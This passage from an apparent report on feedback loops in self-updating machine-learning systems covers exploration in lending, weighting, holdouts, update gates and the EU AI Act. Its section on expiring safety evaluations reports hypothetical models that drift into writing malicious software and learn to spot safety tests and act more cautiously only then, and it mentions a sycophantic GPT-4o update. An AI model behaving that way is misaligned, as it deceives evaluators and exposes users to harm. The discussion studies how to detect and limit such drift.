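In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to unreliable models. They report that a method for closing this gap significantly reduces the drop. Misunderstood requests could well explain the early wrong answers, but they are a weaker explanation for why GPT-4o still did worse after it had received every detail again in one message.

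Training can apparently remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used the test tasks from Laban and Hayashi with five models, including two small ones from Meta. It trained them to wait until they had enough information and then answer as if they had received the whole task at once. The paper concludes that the drop caused by incomplete requests is "largely closeable", although there were only about 100 tasks of each kind. The labels were the models' own answers to complete requests. This form of self-labelling can reduce errors because the models are more accurate on complete requests than on the incomplete ones, where they need to improve.

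## Collecting data that the system's decisions did not select

The lender's model can't correct its estimate for market traders because every new loan goes to someone else. To get data on them, the lender has to let something other than the model, usually chance, decide some cases. That weakens premise 1. If the lender also records how likely each case was to enter the data and corrects for this in training, premise 2 no longer holds. Before releasing the model, the lender can weaken premise 4 by choosing better starting data.

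### Choosing the starting data

To build a representative starting set, the developer draws cases at random from all those the system will decide on and gets an independent label for each. This is easy for a spam filter, because people can read and label any message. To get labels, a lender would have to lend to a random sample of all applicants, including those its loan officers used to refuse.

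A random sample can still contain too few cases of a rare kind, like the ten traders among the lender's first 1,000 loans. The lender can include 100 traders and count each as a tenth of a case when it calculates averages for all applicants. It would refuse traders if more than 20 percent of those in the sample defaulted, but with 100 traders the chance of that is below 0.1 percent.

A strong *prior*, an estimate that the lender holds before it has any data on traders, also reduces the effect of early bad luck. Suppose the lender assumes that traders resemble its other borrowers, of whom 10 percent default, and gives this assumption as much weight as 90 loans. Three defaults in ten loans then raise its estimate only to (9 + 3) / (90 + 10), or 12 percent, so it keeps lending. However, the lender learns more slowly if the assumption is wrong. If traders defaulted 30 percent of the time, it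 would need about 90 loans to them before its estimate passed 20 percent. A prior that is too pessimistic does more lasting damage, because a lender that assumed 25 percent would refuse traders from the first day and never get the data to correct its estimate.

More data do not help if they come from the wrong population. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analyzes small loans that the company Monedo made in Spain. Of 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the normal way, 39 percent went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66 percent of those went bad.

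The figure from the larger sample is therefore about 27 points too low as an estimate for all applicants. Chance explains little of this error, because a random sample of 39,579 loans would typically be wrong by only a quarter of a point. An error of 27 points is typical of a random sample of three loans. Doubling the number of normally approved loans would have reduced the random error but left the figure about 27 points too low.

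### Three ways to explore

*Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes a dilemma that the lender faces once the system is in use. The lender can use a client to improve its risk estimates, or treat the client according to its current estimate of their risk.

The simplest form of exploration is a *fixed random share*. The model decides as usual, but the lender then approves a random share, say 2 percent, of the applicants the model refused. Every applicant now has some chance of a loan, so the lender will eventually collect the data needed to correct any error that leads to refusals. For small groups, this may take many years. If 40 traders apply each year and the model refuses them all, the lender makes an average of 0.8 exploratory loans to them a year. It would need about ten such loans, with one default, to lower its estimate of their default rate from 30 to 20 percent, which would take more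 than twelve years.

*Thompson sampling* explores more where the lender knows less:

1. The lender describes its uncertainty about a group's risk as a probability distribution.
2. For each applicant, it draws one value at random from that distribution.
3. It grants the loan if the drawn value is no higher than its limit.
4. It updates the distribution when it learns the outcome.

Suppose the lender considered every default rate equally likely before it made its ten loans to traders. After three of those loans default, there is still a 16 percent chance that a drawn value is below 20 percent. About six of the 40 traders would get a loan in the first year, even if the lender did not update its estimate during the year. If 30 of 100 loans to traders had defaulted, the chance would be less than 1 percent. Exploration declines as evidence accumulates, but a model that understates the uncertainty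 in its estimate will explore too little.

*Optimistic estimates*, also called upper confidence bounds or UCB, use no random numbers. The lender calculates its estimate and the margin of error, then acts on the favorable end of the range. With three defaults in ten loans, the estimate is 30 percent and two standard errors are 29 points, so the favorable end is 1 percent and the lender approves traders. If traders really defaulted 30 percent of the time, the lender would stop approving them after about 84 loans, including the first ten. The other 74 would lead to about 22 defaults, compared with about seven for the same number of loans to ordinary borrowers. A very unlucky run could still shut out a good group permanently, so standard versions slowly widen the margin for options they have not tried recently.

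### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

In data collected through exploration, a few outcomes represent many refused applicants. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each outcome as 1/*p* cases, where *p* is the probability that the case would enter the data.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The lender's model accepts 6,000, and 95 percent of them repay. It rejects 4,000, but the lender approves a random 2 percent of these, which gives it 80 outcomes. Each stands for 50 people. If 56 of the 80 repay, the estimated repayment rate among the rejected is 70 percent, with a standard error of

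√(0.7 × 0.3 / 80) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 60 and 80 percent. For all 10,000 applicants, the weighted estimate is (5,700 + 56 × 50) / 10,000, or 85 percent. Without weights, the lender would divide 5,756 repayments by 6,080 loans and get almost 95 percent.

The lender takes a loss on the 24 loans that default, and 80 loans are too few to estimate default rates precisely for particular groups. A group of 400 rejected applicants contributes only about eight outcomes, so its estimated default rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many loans.

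The lender needs to record each probability when it makes the decision, because the model, the limit and the amount of exploration all change later. Suppose that in spring it lends to 80 of 4,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse, or 2 percent, and in autumn to 400 of another 4,000, or 10 percent. Of such applicants, 70 percent repay in spring and 90 percent in autumn. The correct average is 80 percent, which the lender can recover by weighting each outcome by the inverse of its recorded probability. If it had lost the probabilities and counted all 480 loans equally, it would get 87 percent.

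Reconstructing the probabilities afterwards is risky because, as Kozodoi and colleagues warn, the weights produce biased results if the lender describes its past policy incorrectly. For example, staff may have overruled the model because of a court judgment that was not in the model's data.

Weighting cannot help where the probability of approval was zero, because there are no outcomes to weight, so weighting alone would not help with the traders. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. If the lender had approved 0.1 percent of the 4,000 rejected applicants, it would have four outcomes, each representing 1,000 people, and a standard error of 23 points. Among exploration methods, approving a random share and Thompson sampling both give each applicant a probability that the lender can record, whereas optimistic estimates usually make it zero or one.

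In the Monedo data, weighting achieved little without exploration. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on normally approved loans, using several corrections, and tested them on randomly approved loans. The table gives the share of bad loans among the 20 to 40 percent of applicants that each model rated safest.

| How the model treated rejected applicants | Bad loans among those it would accept |
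|---|---|
| Ignored them | 23.9% |
| Labeled all of them as bad | 31.4% |
| Gave more weight to accepted applicants who resembled them | 23.5% |
| Labeled a few of them, where its predictions were most confident | 22.1% |

Weighting improved the result by less than half a point. Labeling all the rejected applicants as bad, as the lender did with the forty traders, made the result much worse. The best method, a cautious form of self-labeling, improved on ignoring the rejected applicants by less than two points.

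### Random holdouts in lending, hiring and medicine

A *random holdout* is a group of cases decided by chance instead of by the system. Monedo's random loans are an example. Kozodoi and colleagues used them to test how well a model ranked applicants, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.80. Estimates of this score from normally approved loans were typically wrong by 0.12, an error that was not visible in those loans alone.

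The test was expensive because the 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal loans would have. Kozodoi and colleagues calculate profits for an average loan of $375 at 17.33 percent interest. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulting borrower owes, each default costs it about $220, so the random loans would have cost about $117,000 more than normal ones. Most of Monedo's refusals were right. It usually accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, which implies that 73 to 84 percent of the loans it refused would have gone bad. The study shows that a holdout can expose a misleading test, but it did not examine whether training on random loans stops an error from growing over several updates.

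*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested optimistic estimates on past applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. It compared two models for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants it rated highest, and the other favored applicants whose ratings were uncertain.

| Who chose the applicants | Share the company would hire after an interview | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
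|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with optimistic estimates | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration therefore lowered the hiring rate by five points compared with the other model, but the rate was still far higher than the human screeners'. The models' hiring rates are estimates, because the company had not interviewed everyone the models chose. Li and colleagues calculated them using inverse-probability weighting, which assumes that the screeners did not act on information missing from the data. This is plausible, since the screeners had largely the same résumés as the models and did not meet the applicants. However, this was not a full test of exploration, because the models could learn only from people the company had interviewed. Being hired also reflects the company's own judgment, and performance ratings were available for only a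 small number of workers.

Exploration does not always make a difference. In lending simulations in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), a greedy learner failed to find the best rule when the pool of applicants was fixed, while two exploring methods succeeded. The greedy learner did better when new applicants kept arriving, because their variety provided some exploration without any deliberate effort by the learner.

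In medicine, predictions can change the outcomes they predict, and a holdout addresses this problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested choosing some patients at random and not calculating a risk score for them. Doctors treat these patients as they would have before the score existed, and the hospital trains the next model on their outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them.

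Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the holdout should be. A holdout that is too small makes the new model inaccurate, while one that is too large leaves many patients without a useful score. They prove that, with a well-chosen size and update schedule, the total loss from imperfect predictions grows no faster than about *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients then lead to only about four times the loss. If the hospital never updates the score, or retrains it on patients whose treatment the score influenced, the loss grows at least in proportion to *N*. The proof assumes that risks change gradually, that more accurate scores lead to better care, and that doctors do not apply what they have learned from the score to patients in the holdout.

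The paper's main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 and another gave 13,313, or about 3 percent of patients. The expected number of cases was nearly the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters. By the paper's estimates, withholding the score from women in the smaller holdout would lead to about 15 to 35 more cases among them, while using the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases in the whole population. These figures come from published rates and synthetic data, and no hospital had tried the holdout.

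The evidence from recommender systems is more recent but less direct. *DEGR* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a system that arranges recommended products on the homepage of the Chinese online retailer JD. The system's click-through measure rose by 1.22 percent with a rule that encouraged varied exploration and by 0.72 percent without it. Exploration evidently did not drive users away that week, but the test does not show whether the new data corrected any earlier error.

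### Harm, unsafe actions and consent

Exploration uses some people to improve decisions about others. How much it harms them depends partly on whether it gives them something or withholds it. A trader who receives an exploratory loan gets what he asked for, but he may end up with a debt he can't repay and a damaged credit record. A patient in a holdout loses the benefit of the score. In the earlier example, extra care lowers a group's death rate from 40 to 20 percent. If doctors gave this care only when the score prompted them to, a holdout of 200 such patients would lead to about 40 additional deaths.

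Field experiments do not give a general answer to whether loans harm borrowers. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) studied a South African lender that gave loans at 200 percent annual interest to a random selection of applicants it had first refused. They report significant net benefits for the borrowers across a wide range of outcomes. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran a similar experiment with small business owners in Manila, but the results did not support the usual claim that such loans increase profits, business size and household spending. A lender can't assume that borrowers will benefit from exploratory loans just because they wanted them.

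Some actions are too dangerous to try at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) puts the risks of exploration on a par with those of releasing an untested system, and cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, during a test drive in March 2018. The case illustrates the danger of developing a system among the public, rather than of choosing actions at random. But random steering would add to that danger, including for pedestrians who had no part in the test.

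Those pedestrians also could not have consented. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) argues that, ideally, anyone an action may harm must agree to it. An applicant who accepts an exploratory loan may not have agreed to be part of an experiment. Asking applicants for permission would respect them but make the data less representative. If 60 percent agreed, the other 40 percent would have no chance of selection, and weighting could not make up for their absence.

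Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that avoiding a holdout can be less ethical than using one, because an inaccurate score then harms the whole population instead of a small part of it. They accept that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. They consider holdouts easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often adequate. But their argument concerns total harm, and it doesn't justify putting a particular patient at risk for the benefit of later patients without asking first.

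### Exploring at lower cost

A lender can reduce the harm by exploring only near its decision boundary. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, propose a method for applicants with a single score, such as a credit score:

1. The lender accepts everyone above its threshold.
2. It sets a lower limit and accepts applicants between the limit and the threshold with a small probability.
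3. It keeps applicants from above the threshold in the data for its update with the same small probability, so that they do not outweigh the others.
4. It corrects its estimate of how scores are distributed, then recalculates the threshold and the limit.

Although applicants below the limit never get a loan, Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates still approach the truth if the distribution has a single peak and the lender needs to learn only one number about it, such as its median. Without exploration, the estimates stay too high. In their simulations, exploring without a lower limit corrected the error faster but also accepted people with very low scores. Bounded exploration did better when such mistakes were counted more heavily. Bounded exploration still needed enough applicants. In a test on income data, one group had only 1,080 qualified members, and the estimate for them had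 not reached the true value by the end.

The proof works because the outcomes of applicants near the boundary help predict those of everyone else. They may not help predict those of the traders. If the lender estimates the traders' risk separately and explores up to an estimated risk of 35 percent, it will include them at an estimate of 30 percent. Had six of the first ten loans defaulted, the estimate would have been 60 percent, and the lender would never have tested it. Bounded exploration can therefore miss the largest errors. Yang and colleagues also note that it may offer new opportunities unequally to different groups, because their fairness rules do not cover exploratory decisions.

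Another option is to test people the system would otherwise reject by offering them a smaller commitment. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, suggest small loans, credit cards with low limits, internships and short contracts. These limit the loss when they go wrong, but someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one. In the paper's model, such tests correct the data more slowly than full loans would, but cost less overall under certain conditions.

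Sometimes no new exploration is needed because human decision-makers already disagree. If a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, a lenient officer may approve people whom a strict one would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods for learning from such differences, and Li and colleagues used the random assignment of screeners to check their hiring results. This approach provides no outcome data on people whom every officer would refuse.

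A lender testing a model can also estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly assigned random outcomes to rejected applicants, with probabilities based on existing risk scores, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in the Monedo test from 0.12 to 0.01 without any new loans. But the researchers could confirm the improvement only because Monedo had made its random loans.

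Finally, the lender can limit how long it explores. Yang and colleagues lower the probability of exploration either on a fixed schedule or as the number of wrong decisions comes closer to what the model predicts. Stopping after the first few defaults would bring back the hot stove effect. The lender could instead decide in advance to make 50 loans to a group unless losses pass a limit that bad luck alone would rarely reach. If the lender stops exploring completely, it may not notice when a refused group becomes more reliable. The proof for bounded exploration requires the probability of exploration to stay above zero in every round.

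## Checking, limiting and reversing updates

Random loans give the lender some data on traders, but its next model can still learn an old error from its other records. If a system updates itself without constant supervision, the operator needs checks that limit how much of an error reaches the next version (premise 3), and a way to undo failed updates. Most of these checks are ordinary software practice, and there is little published evidence on how well they stop feedback loops.

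### One update from start to finish

Suppose an email provider's spam filter handles 50,000 messages a month and updates itself monthly. Staff read 1,000 randomly chosen messages without seeing the filter's decisions. For the other 49,000, the provider has only the filter's decisions and a few hundred corrections from users. Most of these corrections are for spam that reached the inbox, because few people check their spam folder.

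The provider first records whether each label came from staff, a user or the filter. It also records which version of the filter handled the message, and whether the person who labeled it had seen the filter's decision. Without that last detail, a label can look independent when it isn't, like the report of a radiologist who accepted a model's false alarm. Users' corrections need a separate category. If the provider treated them as a random sample, it would train the filter as if it often missed spam but hardly ever blocked ordinary mail.

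Next, the provider decides how much weight to give the filter's own decisions. Leaving users' corrections aside, the filter supplies 98 percent of the labels. If its decisions overstate an error by a factor of 1.2, as in the earlier example, the amplification factor is about 1.18 and the error grows. Counting each of the filter's decisions as a fiftieth of a message reduces their share to about half and the amplification factor to 0.59, so the error shrinks. With a weight of a tenth, the factor would be about 1 and the error would persist. Excluding the filter's decisions would keep the old error out of the labels, but the filter would have only 1,000 messages a month to learn from.

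The provider now trains a new version, the candidate, while the current filter stays in use. The provider tests the candidate on a *reference set* of 1,000 independently labeled messages that are never used for training. If the candidate passes, it runs in *shadow mode*, in which both versions classify every new message but only the current filter's decisions are applied.

Suppose they disagree about 400 of the month's 50,000 messages, and staff read 100 of these. If the current filter is right about 60 and the candidate about 40, the candidate's accuracy is lower by

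(0.6 − 0.4) × 400 / 50,000 = 0.0016

or 0.16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.08. Comparing the two versions on the reference set would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, although it uses ten times as many labels. Reading only the disagreements is efficient, but it misses every error that the candidate inherited from the current filter, because both versions make it. The provider should therefore run the original version in shadow mode too.

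Shadow mode also can't show the consequences of the candidate's decisions. If only the candidate would accept a loan applicant, for example, the lender doesn't learn whether that applicant would have repaid. The provider therefore releases the candidate in stages, first to 1 percent of users, then to 10 percent and finally to everyone. This limits the harm a bad update can do, but a small first stage can miss rare faults. One percent of users receive about 500 messages a month, so a fault that affects one message in 1,000 has only a 39 percent chance of occurring in that time. In lending, a stage of a few weeks is too short to measure defaults.

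A staged release also needs a measure of success that the training did not use. User ratings could not be that measure for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, because its training had used them.

### Comparing every candidate with a fixed baseline

A *gate* is a test that a candidate must pass before release. Suppose the provider's gate rejects a candidate only if it scores more than one percentage point below the current filter on the reference set. The original filter is 90 percent accurate, and each of the next ten updates lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. All ten will probably pass, because each gets only about two more of the 1,000 reference cases wrong than its predecessor. Together they reduce the filter's accuracy to 88 percent.

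Chance alone can change a score by more than a single update does. The standard error of a score on 1,000 cases is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about 1 point. The provider can compare two versions more precisely than this, because both take the same test and only the cases that they answer differently affect the result. Suppose an update gets six cases wrong that its predecessor got right, and four right that its predecessor got wrong. The net loss is two cases, with a standard error of about √10, or three cases, so the provider can't tell the loss from chance. With this rate of disagreement, it would need about 10,000 reference cases for a loss of 0.2 points to equal two standard errors.

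The total loss is much easier to detect. If the tenth update gets 25 cases wrong that the original filter got right, and five right that the original got wrong, the net loss is 20 cases and the standard error is between five and six. The same one-point limit would probably have stopped the decline after about five updates if the gate had compared each candidate with the original filter. The provider must therefore compare candidates with a fixed baseline, whatever other comparisons it makes.

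Researchers who test new drugs call such a gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem for software that diagnoses patients. It measured the software's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A candidate could pass the gate only if tests showed that it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

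In one simulation, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated. In another, the candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the software's final sensitivity, and its final specificity was almost the same.

| What the gate compared each candidate with | Candidates that slowly got worse | Candidates that improved, then rose and fell |
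|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first version stayed in use | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing candidates only with the latest version failed in the first simulation, and comparing them only with the original version did poorly in the second. Software that has improved from 70 to 80 percent can lose most of that gain and still be better than the original. A gate should therefore keep the original version as a baseline and add another baseline whenever a new version is clearly better.

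Repeated testing also gives bad candidates more chances to pass by luck. If a gate approves 5 percent of harmful candidates, it has a 64 percent chance of approving at least one out of 20. The strictest gate that Feng and colleagues tested limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2, which makes each test harder to pass.

The disadvantage is that good updates reach patients later. In a simulation where the software kept learning from new patients, its first version had a sensitivity of only 57 percent. Over 40 rounds, sensitivity averaged 82.5 percent with the strict gate and 92.2 percent when every update went straight into use, although both ended at about 95 percent. The strict gate did most of its harm early, when the software was least accurate. A gate can therefore prolong the effect of poor starting data (premise 4).

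The strict gate failed when the ranking of the models changed over time. Software updated through it ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for software that never changed, because bad updates looked better at certain moments. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error limits hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

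Feng and colleagues also assume that the test data represent the current patients and have correct labels, and they leave the difficulty of obtaining those labels to other work. An avalanche effect can violate both assumptions. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose results would probably change what patients and doctors do, so the correct diagnosis might be impossible to measure. A gate that used data violating these assumptions could approve an update for repeating the system's earlier errors.

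### How the reference set ages

Suppose a new kind of message makes up 10 percent of the provider's mail after a year, but none of the reference set. A candidate update raises accuracy on these messages from 50 to 90 percent and lowers it by one point on all others. Overall accuracy rises by about 3 points, but accuracy on the reference set falls by one point, so the candidate may fail the gate. If a later update made the model worse at handling the new messages, the reference set would not show that either.

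The provider can add newly drawn and independently labeled messages every month, but scores from different years aren't directly comparable. Suppose the filter scored 90 percent in January and scores 88 percent on new messages in December. If the January version scores 84 percent on the same new messages, the mail has become harder to classify and the updates have helped. If it still scores 90 percent, the updates have made the filter worse. The provider therefore has to keep the old version as well as its score. After a few years almost any candidate will beat the January version on current mail, which is another reason to add newer baselines.

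A reference set also becomes less reliable each time the provider uses it to choose between candidates. If 100 candidates are all really 90 percent accurate but make different mistakes, the highest-scoring one will get about 92.4 percent by luck. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing candidates only on data collected after the developer proposed them.

Average accuracy can hide a serious error about a small group. In a representative set of 1,000 loan applicants, about ten are market traders, nine of whom would repay. A model that refuses all ten makes eight more mistakes than one that accepts them all. Its accuracy is therefore only 0.8 percentage points lower, so it would pass a gate that allows a one-point drop. The lender can include 100 traders in its reference set and require a minimum accuracy for them. Feng and colleagues also suggest testing subgroups separately. But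 the lender needs a random holdout to find out whether refused traders would have repaid, and by the time it knows the outcomes, its reference set may be a year or more out of date.

### Signals that reveal an avalanche effect

Between updates, the operator can watch for signs of a feedback loop. The following table compares three measurements in two earlier examples. The spam filter is the one that sets its threshold using its own labels in a mailbox with 10 percent spam.

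| What the operator measures | Spam filter, over three rounds | Lender that refuses all traders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive decisions | Messages marked as spam rise from 6 to 29 percent | Loans to traders fall to zero once, then stay there |
| Agreement with stored labels | Perfect, because the labels are its own decisions | Normal, because the records contain no new traders |
| Accuracy on random cases with independent labels | Falls from 93 to 79 percent | Low for traders, if the lender approves some at random |

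*Narrowing decisions* are the easiest sign to measure. The operator can count how many groups still get loans, how many different products a system recommends or how often it gives the same answer. The spam filter's decisions also become more one-sided, because it marks more and more messages as spam. But a wave of real spam would have the same effect, so the change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error. An alarm that responds only to changes would miss the lender's error after the first year, because the number of loans to traders stays at zero.

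*Rising confidence without rising accuracy* is a stronger warning. If a filter's average confidence rises from 92 to 97 percent over several updates while its accuracy on independently labeled messages stays at 90 percent, training on its own labels may be making it more confident. This sign does not appear in every loop, since the lender's estimate for traders can stay at 30 percent without the model becoming more certain.

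The most direct evidence of an avalanche is a growing gap between logged and independently measured performance. If staff read 200 random messages in each round of the spam example, they would find on average 14 errors at the start and 32 after two rounds, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The filter's own records would show no errors. This check needs few labels because it measures only the overall error rate, but finding errors involving a rare group would take a much larger or more targeted sample.

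Several common measures can improve while the underlying error grows. Overall accuracy rose in this way with the dog pictures, and so did the reward when a language model learned from its own majority answers. Complaints can also fall when a system gets worse, because the people it serves badly may stop using it.

### Why restoring an old model may not be enough

An operator that has kept an earlier version of a model can restore it quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But restoring it doesn't change the data collected since that version, so the model can learn the same error again in the next update.

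Suppose the lender discovers that labeling the forty refused traders as bad risks has raised its estimate of traders' risk to 86 percent. It restores the previous model, which estimates that risk at 30 percent. This model also refuses all traders, and another forty apply during the year. The result of the next retraining depends on what else the lender has changed.

| What the lender does | Next estimate of the traders' risk |
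|---|---|
| Restores the model but keeps the false labels and adds forty more | 83/90, or 92% |
| Also deletes the false labels and stops making new ones | 3/10, or 30% |
| Also lends to the forty new applicants, of whom four default | 7/50, or 14% |

Only the last estimate is below the lender's limit of 20 percent. Cleaning the data stops the error from growing, but the lender needs new outcomes to correct it.

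Cleaning the data depends on records of where the labels came from. If the records do not separate refusals from real defaults, the lender can't tell which of the 43 bad risks to delete. It should keep the repayments and defaults it observed, because those labels are correct even if a faulty model chose the borrowers, but it still has to correct for that selection.

The operator may also have to change how the system updates. In the mailbox with 10 percent spam, the update rule caused the decline, so restoring the first threshold and deleting every label would only start it again. Periodically resetting the weights helped in test-time adaptation, but it would not remove stored labels or an agent's memories.

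The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The operator has to go back to weights from before the error and retrain without the faulty data. Even then, some effects of the old decisions will remain. People who stopped using a voice assistant may not come back, and a borrower who defaulted because of a high interest rate still has the default on file.

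### When reviewers defer to the system

People can review the system's decisions to stop errors from entering the data, but how well this works depends on how often they notice mistakes. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking carefully for other evidence. Clinicians can also develop *alert fatigue*, where they start to ignore warnings because they see so many.

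Frequent updates make it harder for reviewers to know how much to trust a system. A doctor may have learned when the last version tended to be wrong, but the next version may make different mistakes. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that these systems may change faster than doctors can adapt, even though doctors are used to changing tools and treatments. They also expect some doctors to choose what data they enter in order to influence what the system learns. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally.

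Poor review can do more harm than no review if the operator treats the results as independent labels. Suppose the email provider's staff check another 5,000 of the filter's decisions each month, and the provider gives the staff's labels full weight. Each of the filter's other decisions still counts as a fiftieth of a message.

| How staff check the 5,000 messages | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
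| No extra check | 0.59 |
| They see the filter's decision and correct 10 percent of its errors | 0.94 |
| They see the filter's decision and correct 90 percent of its errors | 0.24 |
| They label the messages correctly without seeing its decision | 0.15 |

In this example, the review helps only if the staff correct at least half of the errors. If they correct fewer, the extra weight on the reviewed labels does more harm than the corrections do good.

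The provider can measure how much its reviewers defer to the filter by occasionally showing them a wrong decision for a message whose correct label it knows. If they accept 90 out of 100 such decisions, the provider should give their other reviews little more weight than the filter's own labels. Reviewers should also see a random selection of messages, not just those the filter labels with low confidence, because a feedback loop can lead it to label messages wrongly with high confidence.

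Expert review also takes time, and a company that updates its model every few hours can't wait for a full study of each version. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with an automatic gate approving or rejecting updates in between. The gate would then have to stay within its error limits only between expert analyses.

### Why safety evaluations expire

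An evaluation before release becomes a less reliable guide to a model's behavior if the model then learns from its users. In a January 2026 article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software in testing. After release, some users object when it refuses a request. Many of them have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and it refuses less and less often even though no one has attacked it or deliberately changed its rules.

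The article describes two other ways an evaluation can become outdated. The assistant could learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them legitimately, and so acquire abilities it did not have when tested. It could also learn to recognize the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one than with ordinary users. More frequent testing would not necessarily solve the second problem, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

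These examples are hypothetical because the leading language models do not yet learn continuously on a large scale. The article also does not measure how quickly evaluations expire.

The article makes four proposals. *Drift bounds* would require a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested. *Update logs* would record what the model learned after release. *Compartmentalization* would keep the parts of the model responsible for safety separate from the parts that continue to learn. *Continuous certification* would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring by regulators. According to the article, none of these is fully developed.

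The closest tests of drift bounds and compartmentalization are the earlier experiments with image classifiers. In those experiments, keeping the weights close to their original values or freezing the teacher usually limited the loss of accuracy. The experiments used distorted pictures, so they do not show that either method would keep a language model refusing harmful requests.

A drift bound also misses any error that was already present at the evaluation, such as the lender's unchanged estimate of 30 percent. A limit on changes in the weights can also fail because a small change in the weights may alter the model's behavior a great deal. A limit on changes in behavior is more direct, but it works only for the behavior that someone tests. Like a gate, it should apply to the total change since the evaluation, not since the last update.

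Logs helped researchers explain the sudden rise in unsafe answers in the customer service simulation, but only after the agent's behavior had changed. Logs are therefore more useful for repairing a system than for preventing the error.

The article also suggests checking the inside of a model after each batch of updates. If researchers knew which internal features make the model refuse harmful requests, they could check whether those features were still there, and perhaps notice a loss before the model's behavior changed. Current methods for doing this are designed for models that stay the same, and they would have to use far fewer resources to be practical after every update.

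Evaluating such systems is harder still when each customer's copy learns separately. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that copies of one medical system may come to behave differently in different hospitals, so regulators might have to monitor every copy. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one such failure among 100 hospitals would be 63 percent. Hospitals could instead train a shared model without pooling their patient records, a method called *federated learning*. This would keep the copies identical, but an error in the shared model would affect every hospital, and some patients might be better off with a model adapted to their own hospital.

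### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act directly addresses this kind of feedback loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any remaining feedback loops with appropriate measures. The current text is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act with the latest amendments by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

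This rule does not apply yet, because the EU postponed it in July 2026 along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. For systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI that is high-risk because of its role in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help companies comply.

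The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private lender that introduces its model in November 2027 might therefore avoid the rule for years. Whether it does will depend largely on whether regulators treat yearly retraining as a significant change.

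The wording of Article 15(4) clearly covers a system that trains on its own decisions, but it is less clear whether it covers the lender that refuses all traders, because the refusals affect the later data only by leaving cases out. The article also sets no numerical limit and does not require an independent reference set.

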